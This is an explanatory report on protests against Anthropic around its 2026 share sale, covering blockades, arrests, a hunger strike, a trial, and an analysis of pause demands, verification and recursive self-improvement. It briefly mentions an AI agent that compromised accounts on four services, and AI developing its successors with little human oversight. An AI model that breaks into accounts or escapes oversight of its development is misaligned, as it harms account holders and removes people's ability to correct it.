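Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November 2026. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters that day, and police arrested four of them for blocking the front doors. One of them was Guido Reichstadter, who had fasted outside the same building a year earlier. The following Monday, Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike there, and he was still fasting on 2 December.

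Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, puts the valuation at $2 trillion. The higher figure may include a rise in the share price after trading began.

### What the share sale gave the activists

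Anthropic warned investors about the same risk the activists had been warning about. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026), an article on the local news site Mission Local, reported that the company told investors advanced AI acting on its own could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if the safeguards were poor. Pho treats this warning as part of the sales pitch, presumably because a technology that dangerous must also be very powerful. A simpler explanation is that companies selling shares to the American public have to disclose serious risks, though both explanations could be true.

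Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reported that Anthropic had also disclosed passing a threshold that required precautions against recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mint reported that the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. In September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions.

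An AI that writes most of the code is still some way from designing its successor. In June, Anthropic had said that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, but that people were better at deciding which experiments were worth running, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). If that was still true in November, people still had a part in the process. But the activists could now point out that Anthropic had told investors it was moving towards AI development without them and hoped to profit from it. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, made a related complaint the day before trading began, when it published the MisAnthropic Statement accusing the company of going back on its safety commitments.

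Stop AI began protesting on Tuesday 17 November, two days before the IPO. KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026) reported that its members stood outside Anthropic's headquarters and sang that unless people stopped the AI race, "we kiss our privacy goodbye". Some protesters worried about what would happen if an AI bubble burst. Both worries are more ordinary than extinction, and probably easier to share with someone walking past. The many newly rich employees were another possible local grievance, but Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, told KALW that he expected their effect on things like housing to be marginal. He thought jobs or charitable donations might even rise in the short term.

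### The rally

Two groups had gathered outside the building by 11:00 on the 19th, and Katsuyama describes two separate rallies. One of the groups was Ban RSI, which wants to ban recursive self-improvement in AI. Stop AI held its own protest, a sit-in that began at noon.

UA.News reported about three dozen protesters at 11:00. Pho and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) both give a total of more than 100. The figures are compatible if most people arrived later, around the time of the sit-in. Far more people came than the two dozen or so who marched in September, also on a working Thursday, but fewer than in July, when the march probably drew somewhat more than 200.

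Protesters carried signs and chanted in front of the office. David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who had also spoken at the March protest, addressed the crowd, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress. Jacob Coxon, who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, was among the protesters.

The main demand was a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), whereas the earlier marches on the labs had asked for a conditional pause. Sydney von Arx of Ban RSI wanted a global ban and said that AI systems should not create other AI systems. RSI is the step that the activists fear most, and the demand was timely because Anthropic had just written about RSI in its filing.

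People came for other reasons too. KQED found concerns ranging from an AI bubble to labs doing their research with powerful models they can't control. People with either concern can object to the share sale, but they would probably disagree about almost everything else, because the first group thinks the industry may be worth much less than investors believe and the second thinks the technology may soon be more powerful than anyone can handle.

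### The blocked doors

Stop AI members blocked the front doors to the lobby. By 2:30 pm, Pho had seen at least four protesters in handcuffs. As officers dragged one of them away, the crowd, much smaller than at midday, chanted "Stop AI!" Police then formed a wall around the front door, while the group's remaining members held up signs and paced around the building.

Katsuyama reports that the police acted at the request of the building's owner, so Anthropic itself may not have asked for the arrests. KQED put the number of arrests at "around four". Lieutenant Mark Moreno of the San Francisco police confirmed to Pho that there were four and that Reichstadter was one of those arrested. Pho's account of Moreno's statement does not name the other three.

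Moreno said the four would each get a ticket and a court date and then be released, and Katsuyama reports that police issued citations. A citation orders a person to appear in court, but prosecutors decide separately whether to file charges. It is unclear which offences the citations listed, or whether prosecutors had charged any of the four by early December.

The blockade can't have affected the share sale much, since that took place on an exchange across the country. If it began with the noon sit-in, it lasted at most two and a half hours, and employees may have had other ways in. It did attract attention, and Pho and KQED both put the arrests in their headlines, although nearly everyone who came that day seems to have stayed within the law.

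### The protest in New York

About 30 people protested on the same day outside Nasdaq's headquarters in Times Square. Their flags read "STOP TECH OLIGARCHS" and "FREEZE AI: END ICE, END WAR" (ICE is the federal immigration agency). One speaker, whom UA.News names as the state senator Aber Kavas, said that investment in AI came directly at the expense of investment in people. Jose Gonzalez, a policy researcher at the non-profit New York Communities for Change, wanted stricter regulation. Others brought up the environment, national security and Flock cameras, which read cars' number plates.

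Extinction and RSI hardly figure in this account. The New York protesters targeted the same company on the same day, but their complaint was mostly about who holds power now and how they use it. A new law could satisfy many of them without slowing the training of frontier models.

UA.News also reports that police detained several of the New York protesters. This is weak evidence, because UA.News was summarising another outlet's story. It does not mention the arrests in San Francisco, so it may have mistakenly placed them in New York.

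### Where the tactic came from

Stop AI had been blocking doors for two years before it blocked Anthropic's. From October 2024 to February 2025, Reichstadter, his co-founder Sam Kirchner and other members repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

The protest at OpenAI's headquarters that led to a trial took place on 22 February 2025. KQED reported that Kirchner announced through a bullhorn, "We're gonna lock the doors now to this company." Reichstadter said the group had a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat to people's lives. He then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door, and the protesters sat down in front. Officers told them they were on private property and could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. According to prosecutors, the protesters refused to move. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters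 in San Francisco* (2026) reports that someone cut the chain and police cited the protesters.

The chain probably kept very few people from their work, because it was a Saturday and OpenAI's offices were closed. Few members took part. The group had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest, but police arrested three, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

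Stop AI hoped to achieve more through a trial than through its protests at OpenAI. Three defendants, Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, readily admitted to KQED that they had prevented business at OpenAI, as prosecutors alleged. They wanted to be tried on the misdemeanour charges because a trial would draw attention to their cause. The group said it would be the first time in history that a jury of ordinary people heard about the extinction threat from AI.

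In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to testify. Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at the time, and the incident made national news. Reichstadter saw this as proof that the blockades had worked. Altman's lawyers tried to get the subpoena thrown out, and on 21 November a judge left that decision to the trial judge. Neither CBS News nor the local news site Gazetteer SF mentions Altman testifying.

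### The court order and the trial

After one of Reichstadter's arrests, a judge barred him from OpenAI's premises. On 3 December 2025, two days before the trial was due to start, he announced on social media that he would keep protesting there. Police arrested him at OpenAI's headquarters the next day for allegedly breaking the order. San Francisco County Jail was still holding him without bond on 5 December. The court postponed the trial to 29 January. Kirchner had already missed a hearing, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest.

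Only Kaufmyn's case is known to have reached a jury. She was 68 and had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. At a press conference in November 2025, she said that she and her co-defendants believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," she said, and asked her listeners what they would do.

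In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". That is strong language for people sitting in front of a closed office, although a chained door could endanger anyone inside.

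The judge, Michael Begert, then dismissed the count of interfering with a business. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, attributed the dismissal to First Amendment issues in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. On the remaining counts, Kaufmyn got 14 days in jail, starting on 14 August, and would serve seven because of the credit that prisoners earn. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, a condition Mishaan planned to challenge.

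Stop AI had hoped that a jury would accept its necessity defence, leaving its members free to keep blocking doors. Kaufmyn's trial was a favourable test, because Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's dangers, testified as an expert witness. The jury convicted her anyway. Kaufmyn was surprised and said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". It is unclear whether the judge let the jurors consider necessity, so they may have convicted her without weighing that argument.

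The punishment was fairly mild, though, and a week in jail is unlikely to deter someone who expects extinction within three years. Kaufmyn said she would continue organising from her cell.

It is unclear how Reichstadter's own case over the OpenAI blockades ended. In June, Gazetteer SF described Kaufmyn as the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco, so no jury there had tried Reichstadter by then. He was free for much of 2026, since he joined the march in March and climbed a bridge in Washington in May.

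### Back to a company's door

After her conviction, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was shifting its focus from the heads of AI companies to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She planned to start with Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from her years at City College. Five months later, the group sat in front of Anthropic's lobby. It may never have meant to give up blockades, or it may have thought the IPO was too good an opportunity to miss.

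Reichstadter also risked less by being arrested at Anthropic than at OpenAI. In December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a court order that covered OpenAI's premises. At Anthropic he received a ticket, probably because no such order applied there. He may still be prosecuted, however. Police also only cited the protesters at OpenAI in February 2025, and Kaufmyn was convicted some 16 months later.

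The number of people arrested may matter more to Stop AI than the charges, because the group's plan depends on blockades drawing in more and more participants. Police arrested three people at OpenAI in February 2025 and four at Anthropic in November 2026. In between, AI became a much larger public issue and the crowds at ordinary marches grew into the hundreds, but the number of people willing to risk prosecution seems to have hardly grown.

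### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Callender began his fast on Monday 23 November, four days after the arrests. He had protested at both Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year. His main demand is that Anthropic stop doing recursive self-improvement (RSI), and on one of his signs he plays on the initials by telling the company to stop doing a "really stupid idea". He sits outside the headquarters next to a board showing which day of the fast it is, and posts daily updates on X.

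Some reports counted fewer days of the fast than he did. TechSpot and Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reported that he was on his third day. By his count that was 25 November, but TechSpot published its article on Friday the 27th. Davis, writing the same day, correctly reported that he was entering his fifth day.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined on the second day and planned to fast for four days, until around 27 November. Others came for an afternoon. On Thanksgiving, the fourth day, several people sat with Callender at a table set with empty plates. He thanked them online and wrote that he was grateful "we still seem to have an opportunity to improve our situation".

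Reichstadter had asked for a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, and could not easily stop his fast without either getting it or giving up. Callender, by contrast, published eight conditions, any one of which would end his fast, and some of them have nothing to do with Anthropic. For example, he would stop if he decided that his time was better spent on something else. This makes his strike less of an ultimatum, and makes him less likely to starve himself for longer than he thinks is useful.

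Callender says he will stop his fast if his health gets worse than the limits he has set for himself. Neither Davis nor TechSpot says what those limits are or whether a doctor is checking them. Davis also doesn't say whether Callender takes vitamins and electrolytes, as Reichstadter did, which would affect how dangerous the fast is.

The danger depends mostly on how long he fasts. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi fainted after a week without food, while Reichstadter lasted 30 days without a reported emergency. Ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike in 1981, all after fasting for at least 46 days. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, a later article on how far people who worry about AI are prepared to go, Callender talks to Pho (2026) about the risk of dying.

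One of his remarks is therefore important, and news outlets have read it differently. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that having to fast for 40 days or more would be "bad press for Anthropic", and its headline calls this a threat to go that long. TechSpot took it to mean that he could manage 40 days or more. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on other outlets, says he wants to avoid such a long protest to spare the company bad publicity, which is close to the opposite of what he said. He didn't commit to 40 days, but he expects the fast to make Anthropic look worse the longer it lasts, which will happen only if people keep hearing about it.

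Callender has also asked Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom's office and request a special session of the legislature on RSI. This was a realistic request, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* reported in early December that Newsom was considering a special session to pass his recent recommendations on AI. However, those recommendations included a limit on the speed of automated AI research, the proposal closest to Callender's demand, only as a vague possibility for the future.

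According to InternetUA, Callender says he has spoken with several Anthropic employees and found them sympathetic. This is his own account, which the site got secondhand, and the employees may have been showing kindness to a starving man rather than agreeing with him. If Anthropic agrees to his demand, he plans to take it to OpenAI next. On 2 December, his tenth day without food, he was still outside 500 Howard Street.

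## What exactly do the protesters ask Anthropic to do?

Elliot Callender would end his fast if Anthropic put a warning about extinction on its products. Guido Reichstadter wanted the company to stop its work, whatever its rivals did. Michaël Trazzi's marchers ask Anthropic to promise to stop if the other major labs stop too. Anthropic could print the warning or make the promise without immediately changing how it trains its models.

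### Stopping at once

In his public statement of September 2025, Reichstadter told Anthropic to stop its "reckless actions" but didn't specify which ones. He may have meant training new models and selling access to existing ones, or he may have meant Anthropic's safety research as well. His letter to Dario Amodei made a narrower demand, to stop developing the technology, which arguably would have let Anthropic keep selling the Claude models it already had.

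Stop AI demands that governments impose a permanent ban. Anthropic would probably not survive such a ban, because its business is general-purpose models. The group would first ban any network trained with more than 10^25 operations, roughly what GPT-4 took, and eventually set a far lower limit. It recommends phasing out the larger systems slowly so that infrastructure doesn't collapse, but then says it would prefer a swift limit anyway, because it considers collapse better than extinction.

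Anthropic can't pass such a law, but protesters sit in front of its doors partly to recruit others. Stop AI also claims that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of offices and data centres. Its blockades so far give little support for this, since they closed a few doors for a few hours and many engineers can work from elsewhere.

### Promising to pause if the others do

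At the July 2026 march, Stop the AI Race asked the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", as quoted by Sloan. Other versions of this demand differ in ways that would matter if Amodei agreed. In March, the group had defined the condition as a halt by every other lab in the world, verified by independent auditors. Taken literally, this would have allowed any small lab to block the pause. Trazzi later asked companies to stop if every other major AI company "(and China)" did the same, which could mean that Chinese companies must stop or that the Chinese government must agree. None of these versions sets a length for the pause.

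Trazzi has also become stricter about what counts as a promise. In January he wrote that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had "finally agreed" to a conditional pause, but by the summer he was asking Hassabis for a firm commitment. The stricter standard makes more sense, because someone who says "I think so" in an interview can change his mind without breaking his word. The marchers would therefore not be satisfied with the Anthropic Institute's statement that it expects the company would pause if others verifiably did.

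In September, Trazzi asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause within the city. This demand dropped the condition that other labs also stop, because a local order would bind Anthropic and OpenAI whatever labs in London or Beijing did.

### Ending recursive self-improvement

Davis reports that Callender wants Anthropic to "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Ban RSI, the group that rallied on the day of the share sale, wants a global ban. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and signed the MisAnthropic Statement, calls on Anthropic both to stop immediately and to "push for binding legislation that requires their competitors to do the same" (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

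According to TechSpot, Callender would end his fast if any one of these things happened:

1. Anthropic puts a warning on every product under the heading "AI might kill everyone".
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
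4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt domestic RSI.
5. Callender decides that he could spend his time better on something else, such as finding ways to improve human cognition.
6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past limits he has set for himself.

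Giving up RSI, as Callender's main slogan demands, would not be enough to end his fast, at least in TechSpot's paraphrase of his conditions. Anthropic would have to halt all of its AI research and pay for the lobbying. Eighty per cent of the $81.3 billion it had just raised would be about $65 billion, before counting any revenue, and it is hard to see how a lobbying campaign could spend that much. Tom's Hardware reports that Callender has put the demand more strongly, telling followers that Anthropic should "put all of their money" into lobbying for a treaty. The treaty would presumably be between the United States and China.

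Warning customers would be much easier for Anthropic. The company would have to explain why acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with very different goals, an idea called instrumental convergence. It would also have to state how long researchers have discussed the risk of extinction and describe an incident in which an agent from its competitor OpenAI compromised accounts on four services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. TechSpot points out that Anthropic has already told investors much the same thing about the danger. The warning might embarrass the company and cost it some sales, but it could end a hunger strike against RSI without slowing RSI.

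The table compares what each demand would require.

| Demand | Who must act | What observers would see | Can Anthropic do it alone? | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop developing advanced AI now (Reichstadter) | Anthropic | An announcement, then no new models; confirming that research had stopped would take inspectors | Yes | Probably its place among the leading labs and most of its expected growth |
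| Ban general-purpose AI permanently (Stop AI) | Governments | A law, closed companies and destroyed models | No, though it could close itself | The company |
| Promise a conditional pause (Stop the AI Race) | The head of each major lab | A public commitment in plain words | The promise, yes; the joint pause, no | Little until the other labs agree, then the growth it gives up during the pause |
| End RSI (Callender, Ban RSI) | Anthropic for its own work; governments for a global ban | Nothing obvious, unless someone first defines RSI | Only for its own work | Some of the speed it gains from using Claude in research |
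| Warn users (Callender) | Anthropic | A label on each product | Yes | Embarrassment and perhaps some sales |

### Why the promise costs so little

The conditional pause is the only one of these demands designed around competition between labs. A simple game shows how it works. Lab A and Lab B can each pause or race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to Lab A, and the second is its value to Lab B. The numbers are illustrative.

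| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Lab A does better by racing either way, and so does Lab B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. In July, Axios described the labs as caught in this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma.

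Now suppose Lab A can promise to pause on the condition that Lab B credibly pauses too. If Lab B refuses, Lab A keeps racing and gets 1, the same as without the promise. If Lab B makes the same promise, both pause and get 3. Lab A never has to pause alone, so the promise can only help it, as long as it prefers a joint pause to a race and nobody cheats.

Some labs may not have that preference. A lab that expects to win might value the race at 3.5, above the 3 it would get from a joint pause, so the promise would be a real sacrifice if the others accepted. Refusing to promise is more informative than promising, which shows very little because a lab may be confident that its rivals will never agree. A lab that says it wants a joint pause but won't promise one may prefer to race, or may doubt that anyone could check the others.

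The AI researcher Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about Anthropic's own call for a slowdown in June. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes him calling it a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option the company doesn't plan to take. His point also applies to the promise the marchers want, even if he is wrong about Anthropic's motives.

Even a promise that is easy to make can be useful if each lab is racing mainly because it expects the others to. Stop The AI Race argues that Amodei could make coordination possible by committing first, since the other labs would then know he was willing. Da Rui and Fournes, who help lead PauseAI, make a related point about pauses in general. They call the belief that "a pause is impossible" self-fulfilling, because it is a major reason why no one tries to stop the race.

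The promise has no effect, however, if one major lab refuses to make it, and getting every lab to agree becomes much harder as the number of labs grows. If each of six labs independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all six would agree only about a quarter of the time. The real chances aren't independent, since a promise from one lab puts pressure on the others, but if a single lab kept refusing, all of them would still be racing.

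*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers act without the heads of the labs. They would sign a conditional pledge under their real names, with proof of where they worked. A website would publish only the number of signatures at each company, without naming the company. Once the signatures met an agreed trigger, the website would release the signatories' names. Signatories might stop work, or come to work but do only safety projects. The plan could still work if a few researchers refused to join, whereas Trazzi's would fail if one chief executive refused. But signatories would risk their jobs, while a chief executive risks very little by making a conditional promise.

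### Checking that everyone has stopped

A lab could also promise to pause and then train a new model in secret. In the game above, it would get 4 if nobody noticed, and 1 if inspectors caught it and the race resumed. With a chance *d* of getting caught, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* on average. Honesty is worth 3, so it is the better choice only if inspectors catch more than one cheat in three. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, they would have to catch nearly four in five. The activists believe that RSI could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, in which case a pause would need its best inspectors when the danger is greatest.

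Stop The AI Race called for independent auditors in March but did not describe what they would inspect. The most obvious thing to inspect is computing power, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Stop AI wants governments to track this hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and to deny it to any company that tries to build general-purpose AI. PauseAI's treaty would also involve tracking chips. If a lab doesn't have enough computing power to train a larger model, outsiders don't have to rely on its assurance that it isn't training one.

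Tom's Hardware objects that training is "physically invisible", since it needs only data centres with the right equipment. This is partly right, because someone counting chips from outside can't tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, though a data centre large enough for frontier training is hard to hide. Stop AI admits that any fixed limit on computing power will eventually become obsolete, because better algorithms will let developers do more with the same amount. A pause that covered only large training runs would also leave the labs free to improve their algorithms, refine finished models and stockpile chips, so they could move faster than before once the pause ended.

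Auditors inside the labs could see more. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic removed a good deal of information from the public version. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind questioned the study's rigour, partly because of these redactions. In a real pause, rival labs would most need convincing, and they would have to trust an auditor whose evidence they could not see.

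The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to measure progress across the industry. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a steady fall during a supposed pause would be suspicious. But it would not reveal improvements made after a base model was finished, and a lab could cheat by leaving its newest model out of the figures.

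None of these methods yet looks strong enough to sustain a worldwide pause. Fortune (2026) reported in July that labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules to verify a slowdown, and that some experts favoured an agreement like those on nuclear arms. Governments could compel a reluctant lab to admit inspectors, whereas Trazzi's demand relies on labs to admit them voluntarily. Government enforcement would make the voluntary promise a first step towards something closer to PauseAI's proposed treaty.

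### The case against stopping alone

Reichstadter wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals openly carry on, so his demand doesn't require an auditor to protect Anthropic from rivals that cheat. In the game above, stopping while others continue is the worst outcome for the lab that stops. Fortune reported that a lab slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. Some at Anthropic also believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they do. According to this theory, as Fortune (2026) described it in September, Anthropic therefore has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely.

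Reichstadter held that anyone who admits to endangering others must stop or justify it, and a competitor's recklessness seems a poor justification. A second reply is to change the game's payoffs. A lab that races alone gets 4 only on the assumption that someone can win. If a race to superintelligence ends in extinction whoever gets there first, every outcome in which anyone races is worth 0. A lab then loses nothing by stopping alone, and a joint pause is the only good result. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether it matters who builds superintelligence first. Anthropic's defenders think it matters a great deal, while Stop AI thinks it hardly matters because it believes nobody could control the result.

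The same problem arises between the US and China. When AI employees petitioned Washington in July for a way to slow development, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, made the opposite complaint about the labs whose leaders had signed, writing, "They could just stop." He was accusing them of bad faith rather than endorsing a pause, but Reichstadter had been telling Anthropic for almost a year that it could stop.

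Stop AI argues that the race has to stop first in the United States because the leading companies are all there. It cites a 2023 poll in which 67% of Americans favoured restricting how powerful models can become, even at the risk of falling behind China. If China and Russia carry on after the United States stops, the group plans to help people there resist their governments peacefully, though it admits that this may fail. The poll shows, at most, that Americans would accept the risk, and it isn't evidence that China would stop. The plan depends on mass protest succeeding against the Chinese government, which is doubtful, and the activists who want a treaty have a more plausible answer.

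### Where does ordinary AI-assisted coding end?

Much the same objection applies to a ban on RSI. Tom's Hardware reports that supporters of RSI say other labs or countries would continue if one stopped, and Callender answers with his treaty. But a treaty would have to define RSI, which is a difficulty the other demands largely avoid. Programmers everywhere now use AI to write code, and some of the code Anthropic's programmers write with Claude helps to train the next Claude.

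*Iron Makes Iron* defines weak recursion as a technology being a key input into its own production, and argues that using AI to improve AI is long-standing practice. It says the law should ban letting AI systems control the development of their successors with little or no practical human oversight. It warns that a broader ban would sacrifice economic growth and progress in fields such as medicine. The paper was written by an OpenAI employee, who has an obvious interest in a narrow ban, but the distinction is still useful.

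Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* doubts that there is anything to ban yet. It argues that people invented the methods behind the biggest recent gains, such as giving models more computing time to reason before they answer, and that Anthropic is describing the ordinary use of AI at work. The article responded to Anthropic's statements in June, before METR's study, and the case for calling all of this ordinary has weakened since.

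A ban could limit the share of code that AI writes, which would be easy to state but would also apply to firms whose programmers still make every important decision. A limit on how much AI speeds up research would come closer to what the activists fear. Anthropic already uses a test of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Davis reported that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold, but the wording Anthropic gave investors suggests it was only close. AI's effect on the pace of research is also difficult to measure. Critics of METR's study pointed out that Anthropic had also been buying computing power at a growing rate, which could explain much of the acceleration.

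A rule that people must stay in charge addresses the danger most directly, but it is perhaps the hardest to check. An inspector can confirm that an employee approved each experiment, but it is harder to tell whether the employee understood it or just clicked a button.

Sydney von Arx of Ban RSI says that AI systems should not create other AI systems, which leaves open how much help counts as creating. Stop AI puts the point of no return at the moment AI can invent new AI on its own, better than the best human expert. Regulators might recognise that moment only after it had passed, so the group wants to stop well short of it. It argues that an early halt will have done no great harm if five years go by without AGI, while a late one can't be corrected. Callender's second condition also avoids the question of definition, by halting all of Anthropic's AI research. This is consistent, but it gives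 up the narrowness that made a ban on RSI attractive. Aguirre and Ban RSI still need to define which work Anthropic's programmers could use Claude for and which they couldn't.

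## How have Anthropic and its employees answered?

There is no clear record that Anthropic has publicly answered Guido Reichstadter, the marchers or Elliot Callender. But the company has said a good deal about slowing AI development in general, and some of its safety researchers have said publicly that the danger the activists describe is real.

### Replies to the protesters

Anthropic had not responded publicly two weeks after Reichstadter began his fast in September 2025 and left a letter for Dario Amodei, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter had asked for an explanation of what right Amodei had to risk other people's lives, and he ended the fast without receiving one.

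The company seems to have been just as quiet about the group protests. It has made no known statement about any of the three marches in 2026. When Stop AI sang outside the building on 17 November, Anthropic did not immediately reply to KALW's request for comment, but the station published its report the same day, so this was not necessarily a refusal. Anthropic also does not appear to have commented on the four arrests two days later. On 2 December there was still no sign that it had answered Callender.

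Anthropic hasn't explained its silence. It may have feared that a meeting with one hunger striker would encourage others to try the same thing.

Amodei came closest to giving the explanation Reichstadter wanted in a television interview in November 2025, after the fast had ended. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and people were making the decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He called AI an experiment on which Anthropic was trying to put "bumpers or guardrails". When asked about the charge that the company's caution was theatre, he said people could already verify some of its claims and others would depend on the future. Amodei partly agreed with Reichstadter that nobody had given him the right to decide, but he did not explain why he should keep deciding in the meantime.

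### Protest as a security problem

Anthropic tracks protests for security reasons. Boguslaw, a reporter writing for The American Prospect in September 2026, described a podcast interview in which two Anthropic security managers discussed their work with Samdesk, a company that detects risks for clients. One of them, Keon Ellison, recalled that Samdesk had given them an hour's warning that a planned protest in a large city would start early. They used the hour to reroute an Anthropic executive to a hotel's service entrance. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment.

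The hotel story is weak evidence for Boguslaw's portrayal of this as surveillance of people who oppose AI. In the quoted remarks, Ellison doesn't say what the protest was about, and the incident probably dates from 2024, before any known group protest at Anthropic. Most large companies would want to know about a crowd on an executive's route. An Anthropic job advert is better evidence. It offered $180,000 to $230,000 a year for a specialist to track threats to the company, and it listed "activism" among those threats, along with terrorism and crime.

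Anthropic has good reason to worry about violence. In April 2026 a man followed an employee into the lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. The same month, a man who had applied for a job under a false name and claimed that Anthropic had stolen his work threatened employees' children, possibly because his approach to the company had failed. In June a customer who wanted a refund threatened to come to the office with a pistol. None of these men is known to have been involved in the campaign for a pause. Anthropic told the Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time" to catch people whose conduct is getting worse. It is not publicly known whether the company follows anyone who has fasted or marched.

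Anthropic also told investors that public hostility could hurt its business. In August, Gizmodo cited a CNBC report, based on anonymous sources, that the prospectus for the share sale would treat the backlash against AI as a key risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that the prospectus, published in October, warned of opposition to data centres and of a wider backlash if any company's AI caused a serious accident. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that it also listed disagreement with the company's positions on political and social questions as a risk. Neither article mentions protests at the offices or threats to staff, but the risk factors run to 93 pages, so the reporters could have missed a line about either. If there is none, the company's lawyers probably thought that small protests outside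 its offices would not matter much to shareholders.

### What Anthropic says about slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute. They warned that people would be more likely to lose control of AI once it could design its own successors. They wrote that slowing development, if it could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing", Mint reported. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), they said Anthropic's peers around the world would have to agree to this and the agreement would have to be enforceable.

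These conditions are close to the ones Michaël Trazzi's marchers set for a pause. But the marchers want Amodei to say what Anthropic will do if the conditions are met, while Clark and Favaro said only that a slowdown would be good.

Bloomberg noted that the post appeared days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Gary Marcus called the post cost-free rhetoric and predicted that Anthropic would point to the "least cautious actors" as its excuse for rushing ahead. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, complained that the company warned about a danger and then raced towards it: "you want the government to save us from… you". Sacks has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, so he disagrees with the activists about the danger, but Reichstadter had made much the same complaint about the company's conduct.

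Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who had previously advised Meta, was more hopeful. He remained sceptical but no longer thought a coordinated slowdown was far-fetched. He suggested that labs might at least agree to slow the release of models to consumers, separately from any slowdown in development.

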